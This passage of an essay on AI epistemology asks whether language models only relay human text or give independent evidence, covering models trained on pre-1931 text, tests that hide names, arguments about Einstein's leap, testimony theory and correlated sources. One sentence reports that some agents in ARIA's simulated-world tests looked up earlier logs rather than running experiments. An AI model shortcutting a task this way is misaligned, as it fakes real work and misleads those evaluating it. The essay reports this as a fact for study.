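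She still has the same kind of reason to believe the result as she has to believe a thermometer reading, and it would not matter to her if the model asserted nothing. That reason also covers only calculations like the 50 in the test. The same model might be much worse at deciding which calculation was worth doing.

### Models trained on old text

It is hard to show that a modern model has discovered something people already know, because its training data usually includes it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, suggested a way round this at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers could train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he completed in 1915. A model that did so could not have got the theory from a text.

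张 describes how the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, hoping it would arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. The model once proposed that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics without connecting them.

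That one good answer is also weaker evidence than it looks. Isaac Newton thought that light consists of particles, so the idea was available in old books. Modern text may also have reached the model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hla fine-tuned it on answers that modern language models had written freely. Those answers could contain traces of modern physics even if nobody had mentioned quanta.

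Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model of this kind, with 13 billion parameters, which they trained on 260 billion words and word fragments from English text published before 1931. One of their tests was whether it could learn to program, since its training text predates digital computers. They gave it and related models a few examples of Python and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. The successes were all very short programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, a model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

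It's a small achievement, but no one writing in 1930 could have supplied it. The model combined an example it had just seen with some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation. Levine and his co-authors hope for more from larger models and report that performance on this test improves slowly but steadily with scale.

Leakage is a serious problem for all these experiments. Later information can get into the training text through, for example, a modern editor's footnote or a wrong date in a catalogue. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version could give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues also used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and converse with it during fine-tuning, so its style is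 not purely that of 1930. The earlier version wrote in listicles after such training.

Luo and colleagues worked harder to keep later knowledge out of their own model, which has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. In fine-tuning, they restricted each answer to words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 still got into the model. They traced both to journals and other series that had started before 1913. The catalogue dated each volume by the start of its series, so the filter let later volumes through.

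They also questioned several historical models about 1,744 events, some from before each model's cutoff and some from after it:

| Model | Text up to | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' model | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Hla's model | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

These figures are for the versions that can hold a conversation (for the 1913 model, the better of two). An answer counts only if it gives the right year and adds something correct about the event. If the year doesn't have to be right, talkie's figures rise to 53.3 percent for earlier events and 0.9 percent for later ones.

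Even when leakage is this low, a single leaked paragraph about quanta would spoil a test of whether a model can discover them. The low figures for later events also partly reflect how little some of these models can recall. A model that recalls one in eighteen of the events before its cutoff might also fail to recall later events that were in its training data.

The same weakness makes the failures hard to interpret. Einstein knew the physics of his day thoroughly, while Hla's model couldn't reliably date well-known nineteenth-century events. Poor scans of old books are part of the reason. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on text from standard scanning software gave only 30 percent of the performance of training on human transcriptions. The tests have so far shown the unsurprising result that small models with patchy knowledge of 1900 don't reinvent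 modern physics.

Simulated worlds avoid the problem of old text because no book describes their hidden rules. The British research agency ARIA (2026) has agents work out these rules, but when earlier logs were visible, some agents tried to look up previous attempts instead of running new experiments.

### Hiding the names

An easier method is to disguise the question and put it to a modern model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model with 20 billion parameters on what it calls reinterpretation, in which a scientist keeps a theory's predictions but drops something the theory didn't need. Einstein did this when he kept Lorentz's equations for moving bodies and discarded the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The model had to pick the reinterpretation from two candidates. It saw three historical episodes and two constructed ones, twelve times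 each.

The model was right 87 percent of the time when it could see the names and 48 percent of the time when every name was replaced by an arbitrary label. Guessing would give 50 percent. Also leaving out the statistics about how well each theory fitted the data made little difference, with 53 percent right. The exception was the episode about relativity, which the model got right every time even with the names replaced, apparently because the formula is recognizable whatever letters it uses. The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as though it were recalling the answer rather than judging.

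That is probably right about quasicrystals, a kind of solid with an unexpected symmetry, where accuracy fell from 100 to 50 percent. It is less clear for the two constructed episodes, where accuracy fell from 83 to 25 percent. If these were invented for the test, the model had no history to recall, yet it did much better with names. A name like "ether" conveys meaning as well as prompting recall. Physicists might also do badly if every technical term in a dispute were replaced with a random label. To separate the two effects, researchers could give invented episodes meaningful names, and real episodes new names that mean roughly the same as the old ones.

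A related experiment in biology is harder to explain this way. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined questions that AI agents were meant to answer by analysing data about which genes are active in which cells. When the researchers withheld the data but left the gene names in, Claude and GPT models still answered 85 percent of the questions correctly. With the names hidden, they got about 20 percent right, excluding one task that they recognized from its background description. The models evidently knew the published biology and did not need the experiment, so a correct answer was often no sign that the agent had discovered anything.

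Both studies give people reason to be careful when judging discoveries by models. A model that correctly answers a question from the history of science may well be a conduit, however careful its reasoning looks. This concern does not apply to the 2026 proofs, because there was no published answer for the models to recognize.

### Could a model have made Einstein's leap?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models cannot make a certain kind of discovery. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Suppose that rice smells sour after a week. If Karl knows this rule and knows that a box of rice is a week old, he can deduce that it will smell sour. If he sniffs many boxes whose ages he knows, he can arrive at the rule by induction. If he opens an unlabelled box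 that smells sour, he may guess by abduction that it is a week old, because that would explain the smell. Sometimes the explanation requires a rule that nobody has thought of.

Zahavy's example of such a rule is Einstein's equivalence principle, which says that within a small region nobody can distinguish gravity from acceleration. He argues as follows:

1. Einstein did not get the principle by induction, because there was almost nothing wrong with Newton's theory to learn from. Its one known failure was a tiny drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet.
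2. He did not deduce it, because it was one of his starting assumptions.
3. So he reached it by abduction, and he did this by imagining what a person would feel while falling from a roof or riding in an accelerating lift.
4. Language models work only with text and cannot simulate such an experience.
5. So they could not have found the principle.

Zahavy grants that a current model, given Einstein's principles, could plausibly derive the theory and weed out faulty assumptions like the one that delayed Einstein by two years. Einstein already had his principles in 1913, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations. They rejected the equations because they wrongly thought that these disagreed with Newton's law for weak gravity.

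An experiment by Mullainathan and his colleagues gives the first step some indirect support, because it suggests that induction can miss a simple law even when data is plentiful. They trained a model on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but 张 reports that it produced a different, incorrect law for each system.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that abduction needs bodily experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in fixed amounts. He worked with equations rather than a thought experiment like Einstein's lift. They also summarize two other replies. Zheng-Xin observes that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations from quantum theory largely by deduction. Farmer suggests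 that some discoveries, possibly including the equivalence principle, consist in recognizing that two familiar things are the same, and that a diagram may be enough for this.

Balani and Panda's own theory is that models lack any mechanism that makes an error serious enough to force them to change the rules, as Planck did. They argue that he did so because classical physics predicted that a hot body would emit infinite energy, an error too large to accept. This history is doubtful, since Helge Kragh and other historians have argued that the infinity played little part in Planck's thinking, and that he was trying to justify a formula that already fitted new measurements. His work is therefore a poor example of an intolerable error forcing abduction, though it is still a good counterexample to Zahavy, because deriving a formula takes no bodily experience either.

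Particle physics offers another counterexample. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes how physicists introduced the charm quark to make certain unwanted effects cancel in their equations, years before anyone detected it. The mathematics came first, and models are now very good at mathematics. Zahavy could partly accept this example, because he limits his argument to the physical sciences and allows that in mathematics the leap might start from formal systems instead of the senses. For the same reason, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture doesn't refute him, even though it needed a new construction.

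Part of Zahavy's case has quickly become outdated. He divides the leap into two stages, imagining a situation and then explaining what happens in it. He says the ARC-AGI puzzles, which require solvers to infer a hidden rule from a handful of examples, already test the second stage. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent on the second version of these puzzles. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If Zahavy is right about what the puzzles test, models can now make that sort of abductive inference, and his argument depends on their being unable to do the first stage, imagining the situation to be explained.

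Uzunoglu and colleagues treat discovery more modestly, as plausible guessing. Their theory divides the statements missing from a model's training data into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a vast remainder that is nearly all false. Let *s* again be the share of training examples that are the only one on their subject, and *δ* the model's miscalibration. Suppose that every candidate on the frontier has a probability between *α* and *β* of being true, and that a proportion *ρ* of the model's unseen statements fall outside the frontier. With enough training data, and under some further assumptions, the expected share of discoveries in the model's output then lies roughly between

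*α*(1 − *ρ*)(*s* − *δ*) and *β*(*s* + *δ*).

Discoveries make up between 1 and 10 percent of the model's statements if *s* is 0.2, *δ* is 0, *α* is 0.1, and *β* and *ρ* are both 0.5. Under the theory, discovery is essentially impossible by any method of learning without a frontier, that is, when every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

Their experiments with chemical formulas and DNA changes agree with the theory's main prediction, that discoveries become more common as *s* rises. With the formulas, this happened even when the number of different chemical systems in the training data stayed fixed, so variety alone can't explain it. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained the models on the same examples three or five times, which made the models less well calibrated as *s* increased.

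The models discovered formulas that no document in the training data reports, and finding them required no bodily experience. But all the formulas are in a language that chemists already had, since any chemist could have written them down and tested them. The theory likewise assumes a fixed set of possible statements, some seen and some unseen. Einstein's principle changed which statements physicists thought worth considering, and neither the formula for *s* nor the experiments show how often a model might do that.

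If a model did propose a principle of that kind, its record on formulas and calculations would be a poor guide to whether the principle was true, and there would be no checker to run. Einstein finished general relativity in 1915, but astronomers didn't measure how the Sun bends starlight until 1919. Until then, physicists had to judge the theory mainly by its arguments and by how well it explained Mercury's orbit. They would have to judge the model's principle in the same way, and it would matter little to them that a model had proposed it.

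## Is human learning any less derivative?

Einstein learned nearly all of his physics from other people, and Grossmann had to help him with the geometry that general relativity needed. Nobody concludes that Einstein was a conduit for his teachers. If learning from others doesn't make a person a conduit, it is hard to see why it should make a model one. This argument from parity has four steps:

1. People learn most of what they know from other people.
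2. People who have learned something from others can still testify to it.
3. So learning from others does not by itself make a source a mere conduit.
4. So the fact that models learned from human text does not by itself make them mere conduits.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Coady observed, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that many people have never seen a baby born, examined the circulation of the blood, or made the observations that show the stars are far away.

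Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, extended the point to experts. He believed relativity was correct but had no evidence for it, and his struggles with first-year calculus suggested he might never be able to get any. But he had good reason to think that physicists had good reasons for believing it. He thought this made his own belief rational, and that people who insist on thinking everything through for themselves end up with cruder, less tested beliefs.

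Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated* describes a later paper, on the mass of the Higgs boson, with 5,154 authors. *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014) calls a scientist "opaquely dependent" on a colleague if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's work or to assess it thoroughly. Many of the 5,154 must be opaquely dependent on their colleagues, but any of them can tell a friend what the mass is.

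The step from the second premise to the third is less secure. Hardwig held that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who has the evidence, and that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layman learns that an expert has evidence for it. If Ines only repeats what her hygiene course taught her about rice, she gives Karl no more evidence than the course booklet would. She is testifying and can answer for what she says, but as a source of evidence for Karl, she is also a conduit.

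The third step needs examples of people who learned from others and also add evidence, and there are plenty. Ines can apply what the course taught her to the box in front of her, and a historian can notice that two chronicles contradict each other. The argument therefore seems sound, though it only removes one bad reason for calling a model a conduit, which is that it learned from people. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose makers had stored a sensible reply to anything a person might say to it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) contrast this machine, known as Blockhead, with real models. Blockhead would be a conduit because it only looks up replies, not because the replies came from people.

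### Borrowed names and borrowed purposes

People also borrow the meanings of their words. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke considered a man who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist. When this man says "Feynman", he still refers to Feynman, because a chain of speakers connects his use of the name to the people who named Feynman as a baby.

But the chain continues only if each new speaker intends to use the name for the same person as the speaker he learned it from. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has started a new chain. Millière and Buckner point out that Hilary Putnam set a similar condition for words like "water", and they regard it as an open question whether models can meet it. They also report Patrick Butlin's suggestion that a model defers to human speakers simply by adjusting its use of words to theirs. This would have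 much the same effect as Kripke's condition, since the model would keep using "Feynman" for Feynman, but it would not require an intention to do so.

A critic can accept all this and still say that people contribute something of their own when they use a borrowed word. Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality", and John Haugeland distinguished original from derived intentionality. A shopping list is about milk only because someone uses it that way, whereas the shopper's thought about milk doesn't seem to depend on anyone using it. John Searle made nearly the same distinction. He held that brains produce original intentionality through their biology, and that no machine could produce it merely by running a program. Haugeland instead objected that computers "don't give a damn".

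Daniel Dennett replied in *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) that human intentionality is derived too. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and plans to sleep until then in a capsule. To protect the capsule, she builds it into a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and bargain with other robots. Over the centuries the robot may form plans she never thought of, though all its purposes ultimately derive from hers. Dennett argued that human beings stand in the same relation to natural selection, which built them as survival machines for their genes, so human purposes are as derived as the robot's.

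The usual answer is that natural selection has no purposes, so human purposes have nothing to derive from. Much the same reasoning applies to models. If a process without purposes can produce creatures that have their own, then a model's origin in training doesn't show that it has none. Searle could still say that only something with the causal powers of a brain has original intentionality. That position is consistent, but his objection would then be to what the model is made of rather than where its words came from.

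Dennett's comparison would fit even better if training resembled the evolution of a species more than the education of a child. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentions an argument that it does, but adds that no experiments yet bear on it. In any case, if the robot's sensors work and it signals a landslide ahead, the signal is equally good evidence for the sleeper whether the robot's intentionality is original or derived.

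### The octopus and the seven fault lines

A better objection to parity is that people learn most things from others, while a model trained only on text has learned everything that way. People can check very little of what they are told against what they have learned for themselves, which was one of Coady's arguments against reductionism, as Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* explains. But even a little contact with the world may be what allows people to understand other people's claims.

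Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English and has never seen the islands taps the cable. It is brilliant at spotting patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, it gets by with a vague compliment. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with any objects. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

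Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and it produced nonsense. Current models give usable advice, partly because people have written so much about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that a system could reproduce a hiking manual without understanding what a bear is. They may be right, but then A could survive by following advice from a system that didn't understand it.

Walter Quattrociocchi gives a more worrying example in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body and has learned how a diagnosis usually sounds only by reading millions of patient reports. The doctor's explanations are fluent and comforting, but a patient who found this out would lose confidence in him at once.

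Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, list seven "fault lines" where they think human and machine judgment diverge:

1. **Grounding.** People start from what they perceive and from the company they are in, while models start from text.
2. **Parsing.** People take in objects and intentions. Models receive fragments of text, and a bad division can turn "therapist" into "the rapist".
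3. **Experience.** People remember events and have an intuitive grasp of objects and other minds, where models have only statistical associations.
4. **Motivation.** Emotions and goals direct human thinking, but models have no aims of their own.
5. **Causality.** People reason about causes, and models rely on correlations.
6. **Metacognition.** People notice when they are unsure and can decline to judge. Models must always produce an output.
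7. **Value.** A person's judgment reflects what she cares about and can cost her something. A model's judgment is only a prediction of text.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't expect added capabilities to close these gaps. They argue that a model that accepts images still does not explore its surroundings, and that search and tools make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty, 2024) adds that people learn language by interacting with others through several senses, whereas models need vastly more text than people do.

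Some of the seven claims are too strong. A model has to produce an output, but the output can be "I don't know". The *Scientific American* article also gives only weak evidence about how models reach their judgments. When 50 people and six models judged the credibility of news sources, the models often reached verdicts similar to the people's, but justified them by patterns in language rather than by facts or past events. A model's written justification may not describe how it reached its verdict. The claim about causality is easier to test.

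### Children, adults and models

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, reasoned that if models can only pass on what people have written, they should be able to give a tool's usual uses but have trouble finding new ones. They gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several models a series of problems, such as how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices for that problem were a ruler (which people associate with compasses), a stove, and a teapot with a round bottom, which was the right answer because it could be traced. Across the series, adults chose the useful object 95.7 percent of the time, children 85.2 percent, GPT-4 75.9 percent, GPT-3.5 58.9 percent and an older OpenAI model 8.9 percent. When the question was instead which object went best with the compass, GPT-4 did about as well as the adults.

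Yiu and colleagues suggested that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for this kind of innovation. But Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children, and nobody concluded that children can't innovate. They wrote 20 new problems with an extra wrong option. When told to assess each object before choosing, GPT-4o scored 85 percent, less than one point below the average of 100 adults. It identified, for instance, that a wig could sweep a floor. Everyone's scores fell when there were more objects to choose from, and with nine options GPT-4o scored 71 percent and adults 79 percent.

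Asked to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, 80 percent of people chose a ruler, but the models nearly always chose a vegetable peeler, because a ruler isn't sharp. Someone who has handled rulers and cucumbers knows that a ruler's edge is thin and hard enough to cut a cucumber. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be difficult to learn without a body.

Yiu and colleagues also used a machine that lights up when someone puts the right block or combination of blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by experimenting. Models given the children's results in words failed to find it, though some cited the researchers' own published articles as the source of their answers, as a conduit would.

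Those models only read about the experiments. In a later version of the task, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) let adults and models choose their own tests. Any of four objects could be special, and the machine lit up either when all the special objects were on it together or when at least one was. That gives 2⁴ × 2 = 32 hypotheses. The "all" rule is harder because a machine that lights up with two objects on it might need only one of them.

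| | "All" rule solved | "Any" rule solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Five other models | 1 to 15 of 24 | 11 to 24 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the "top" human explorers on the "all" rule. But they define top explorers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 solved a larger share of the problems than the average adult. Adults also have trouble with the harder "all" rule in other studies, especially when they can only watch. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which model agents shared this adult bias and lacked the openness of young children.

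These tasks are small, and Samiei and colleagues tested no children. But nobody had written down which objects would light up a particular machine, so GPT-5 had to find out by intervening. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that models only follow correlations in text.

### People who lack the same things

People who know a subject well but lack some of these features show how much those features matter. A historian of ancient Sumer has never seen a Sumerian. She can't experiment on the past, and she comes to no harm if she misdates a king. Yet she can testify about Sumerian kings, and her word is good evidence. It would be worse evidence if she had never compared one tablet with another, or if no new find could prove her wrong.

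In *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to give yellow as the colour of a banana, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups inferred, for example, that two bananas probably match and that two cars may well not, and they gave similar explanations. This is close to the reverse of what John Locke's followers thought, which was that a person blind from birth could learn facts about colour but not understand it. Conversation had evidently taught the blind participants the principles better than the arbitrary facts. A blind person can therefore be a good source on why stop signs are all one colour, though she has never seen one, but not on whether a particular pair of curtains matches a sofa.

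Similarly, hardly any young doctor has seen smallpox, because the last natural case was in 1977. A doctor who knows it only from books can still describe the rash and tell it from chickenpox, and patients would be right to listen to her. She has examined other rashes, though, unlike Quattrociocchi's doctor.

The best reply to all of these examples is that people who lack experience of one subject use their experience of others to make sense of what they read. The historian has never met a Sumerian, but she has been hungry and has known ambitious people, and the blind person has touched bananas. No human being lacks experience altogether, so none of these examples exactly matches a model trained only on text.

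If this general experience affects how good an answer is, its absence should show in the mistakes. Writers leave out what they expect every reader to know, so a system that learned only from writing should do worst on things too obvious to mention, such as what a ruler does to a cucumber. Quattrociocchi's doctor might be excellent at rare diseases with a large literature, yet miss something that anyone who had touched the patient would have noticed. Even if his record were excellent, patients would have reason to worry about cases where the report left out something important.

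### Evidence, status and better equipment

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that their main concern "does not depend on error rates." They worry that people will accept finished answers and stop evaluating claims for themselves. That may well happen, but it is a fact about the people who use the models. If two sources are equally likely to be right about Karl's question, a difference in how they think gives him no reason to prefer one answer to the other. The difference matters to his evidence only if it affects how often a source is right, or on which questions.

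By this standard, motivation and value bear mainly on a source's status, since they help settle whether anyone can blame it or owe it an apology. A stranger who gives directions to a traveller she will never see again has almost nothing at stake, but her directions are still good because she lives there. A used-car dealer is hard to believe precisely because he has a great deal at stake. Still, a source that doesn't care whether it is right needs a longer record of accuracy before anyone relies on it in a new area.

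Perception and correction by failure affect the evidence directly. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and the expert has had a good chance to learn from feedback. The experiment by Samiei and colleagues shows how much feedback matters even over a few minutes. Under the "all" rule, 69 percent of the people who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 percent of those who watched someone else's tests. Another group chose tests but saw the results of another person's instead, and only 12 percent succeeded. In pretraining, a model is most like the people who watched, since it sees the results of experiments that others chose.

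Tools and tests can reduce these differences. Millière and Buckner describe a study in which GPT-4 had to write small text-based games for new tasks. Its programs ran 28 percent of the time at the first attempt and 57 percent when it could read the error messages and try again. Images can reduce them too. If Karl sends the chatbot a photograph of his rice, and visible slime would change its answer, then the answer depends partly on a box of rice that no writer has seen. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that the picture reaches the model only as numbers computed by an earlier stage of processing. But those numbers would be different if the rice were different, which is enough for Karl's purposes.

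Ines can smell the rice, which a photograph doesn't allow, but the bacteria that make old rice dangerous can leave a toxin in it without changing how it smells or looks. If the rice seems fresh, she is relying on what microbiologists have found, as the chatbot is. Her real advantage is that her job in a hospital kitchen lets her find out when she is wrong. If her rice made patients ill, she would probably hear about it within days and change what she told people.

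## When is a model's answer independent evidence?

Suppose Karl reads a leaflet that says week-old rice is unsafe, then asks a chatbot, which agrees. If the chatbot is only a conduit for the leaflet, he should be no surer than before. But if it would probably have disagreed had the leaflet been wrong, its agreement gives him new evidence. A chatbot's answer is independent evidence when errors in the reports he already has do not explain the chatbot's errors.

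Agreement alone doesn't show that one source copied another. Two good thermometers in the same refrigerator nearly always agree, because both respond to the temperature. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, makes the same point with two students who each get five-sixths of the answers right on a logic exam. Even if neither copies, they must agree on at least two-thirds of the questions. So independence has to mean conditional independence, where the reports are unrelated once the truth is held fixed. Among unsafe foods, the chatbot must be no more likely to be right when the leaflet is right than when the leaflet is wrong, and the same must hold among safe foods.

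### Goldman's guru

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of getting that evidence if a claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose leaflets like Karl's are right 80 percent of the time, whether the food is safe or not. A leaflet that says "unsafe" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If Karl began with even odds that the food is unsafe, he multiplies them by 4 to get odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent.

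When the chatbot agrees, he multiplies again, this time by a second ratio. That ratio is the probability that the chatbot would agree with the leaflet if the leaflet is right, divided by the probability that it would agree if the leaflet is wrong.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this ratio to ask whether a layperson should side with the larger group when experts disagree. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They always agree with him, whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and even a thousand followers add no evidence to his opinion, although each is exactly as reliable as he is. Someone who repeats the guru only 40 percent of the time also adds no evidence if that figure is the same for the guru's true and false opinions. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

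Barnett describes a student who copies his neighbour's answers but rolls a die before each one and writes the opposite whenever he rolls a six. He is right more often than not, and he sometimes disagrees with her, but anyone who has seen her paper learns nothing more about the correct answers from his.

Goldman mentions two ways a second opinion can add evidence. The second person can form it without relying on the first opinion, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or the second person can assess the first opinion critically, as when someone listens to an expert's reasons, looks for objections and agrees only because the objections fail. If Karl pastes the leaflet into the chatbot and asks whether it is right, he can hope for the second kind of evidence.

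How much an opinion adds also depends on what the hearer already knows. In another of Barnett's cases, a student asks three reliable friends a question and adopts their most common answer. She may well be more reliable than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who already knows all three of theirs. Similarly, a model that has learned the majority view of three food columnists gives good evidence to Karl, who has not read them, but none to a reader who already knows what each of them thinks.

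### Followers who choose whom to follow

David Coady (not the C. A. J. Coady who defined testimony) thinks Goldman's principle is false in general. In *When experts disagree* (2007), he grants that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that followers' agreement can still be evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate his reason with a weather forecaster. If the sensible people who believe her are good at judging forecasters, their trust is evidence that she is good, even if they are bad at forecasting themselves. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive. Most climate scientists rely on colleagues for much of what they believe about the climate, but they are well placed to judge which colleagues to rely on.

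Jennifer Lackey reached a similar conclusion in 2013. She pointed out that a person can depend completely on another's word and still use her own judgement, by assessing the speaker's reliability, watching for signs of error and comparing the claim with what she already knows. Lackey thinks such a person's agreement adds support. A follower who would repeat anything adds none, but she thinks this is because he is too irrational to count as an expert.

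Someone who just follows a source can still add evidence by choosing the source well. Suppose Karl reads a columnist who says that his rice is unsafe. He thinks she is equally likely to be a good columnist, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a guesser, who is right 50 percent of the time. If he started at even odds that the rice was unsafe, he should now be 70 percent sure that it is. He then learns that Ines, who can always tell good columnists from guessers and follows only the good ones, believes this one. He now knows that the columnist is good, so he should be 90 percent sure, even though Ines has not thought about rice.

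This seems to show that Coady and Lackey are right about such followers, but it doesn't refute Goldman's formula. Given that the columnist has said "unsafe", the chance that Ines follows her is about 64 percent if the rice is unsafe and 17 percent if it is safe, because a columnist who guesses is more likely to be wrong. Ines therefore discriminates in Goldman's sense. Barnett adds that Karl's evidence comes from Ines's assessment of the columnist, not from her agreement. If Ines had told Karl last week that the columnist was good, her agreement today would give him no further evidence.

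Barnett also describes a case that Lackey's explanation does not cover. In it, millions of people judge the sex of a chick by the way it struts, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. They are all rational, and none of them copies anyone. But because they all use the same method, a million of them calling a chick male is no stronger evidence than one of them doing so. Much the same is true of agreement among many copies of one language model.

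It matters whether the user or the chatbot chose the source. If Karl pastes in a leaflet and asks for a summary, the chatbot will repeat the leaflet's claims whether or not they are true, so its answer is no evidence that the leaflet is right. If the chatbot searched the web and picked this leaflet from dozens of pages, its choice is some evidence in the leaflet's favour, provided that it picks reliable pages more often than unreliable ones.

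### A model that copies some of the time

Most cases lie between copying and independence. Suppose again that the leaflet is right 80 percent of the time. The chatbot repeats the leaflet with probability *c*. Otherwise it judges for itself, and is then also right 80 percent of the time. If both say that the rice is unsafe, the likelihood ratio of the two reports together is

4 × (*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)).

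The 4 comes from the leaflet, and the chatbot's agreement multiplies it by the fraction. If *c* is 0.5, for example, the fraction is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the product is 6. The table assumes that Karl started with even odds.

| Probability of copying (*c*) | Chatbot also wrong when the leaflet is wrong | Likelihood ratio when both say "unsafe" | Probability that the rice is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
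| 0 | 20% | 16 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 4 | 80% |

The chatbot is right 80 percent of the time in every row, so Karl can't use its accuracy record or a benchmark score to work out which row he is in. He would have to know how often the chatbot is wrong on the questions that the leaflet gets wrong. If he doesn't know whether it copied, he can treat *c* as his own probability that it did, and a probability of 50 percent also gives 86 percent.

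In this example, the chatbot can contradict the leaflet only when it has judged for itself, so a contradiction always has a likelihood ratio of 1/4 and takes Karl back to even odds, however rarely it happens. Even if the chatbot copies nine times in ten, which makes its agreement weak evidence, its disagreement is as strong as a fresh opinion. This assumes that the chatbot departs from its source only for a reason. Real models also garble their sources and invent claims, like the student with the die, and a contradiction that arises that way is not evidence against the source.

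### Agreement among models

Karl might ask a second and third chatbot. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) consider a patient with diagnoses from two doctors, who may have used the same test results, talked to each other or had similar training. Any of these can make the doctors agree even when they are wrong. Chatbots can be connected in similar ways. Two chatbots may retrieve the same web page, a developer may have trained one on the other's answers, and both have probably learned from much of the same text. Pilditch and his co-authors add that people often overestimate the value of a second report based on the same evidence as the first, though they seem to allow better for a shared background.

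Statisticians have a simple formula for the effect. If *N* sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, then the average of their estimates is as good as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent sources. When *ρ* is 0, the errors are unrelated and ten sources count as ten. When *ρ* is 1, they all make the same errors and ten count as one. In between, averaging removes the errors that are peculiar to each source but leaves the shared part untouched. However many sources there are, the effective number never exceeds 1/*ρ*, so with a correlation of 0.5 a million sources are worth less than two.

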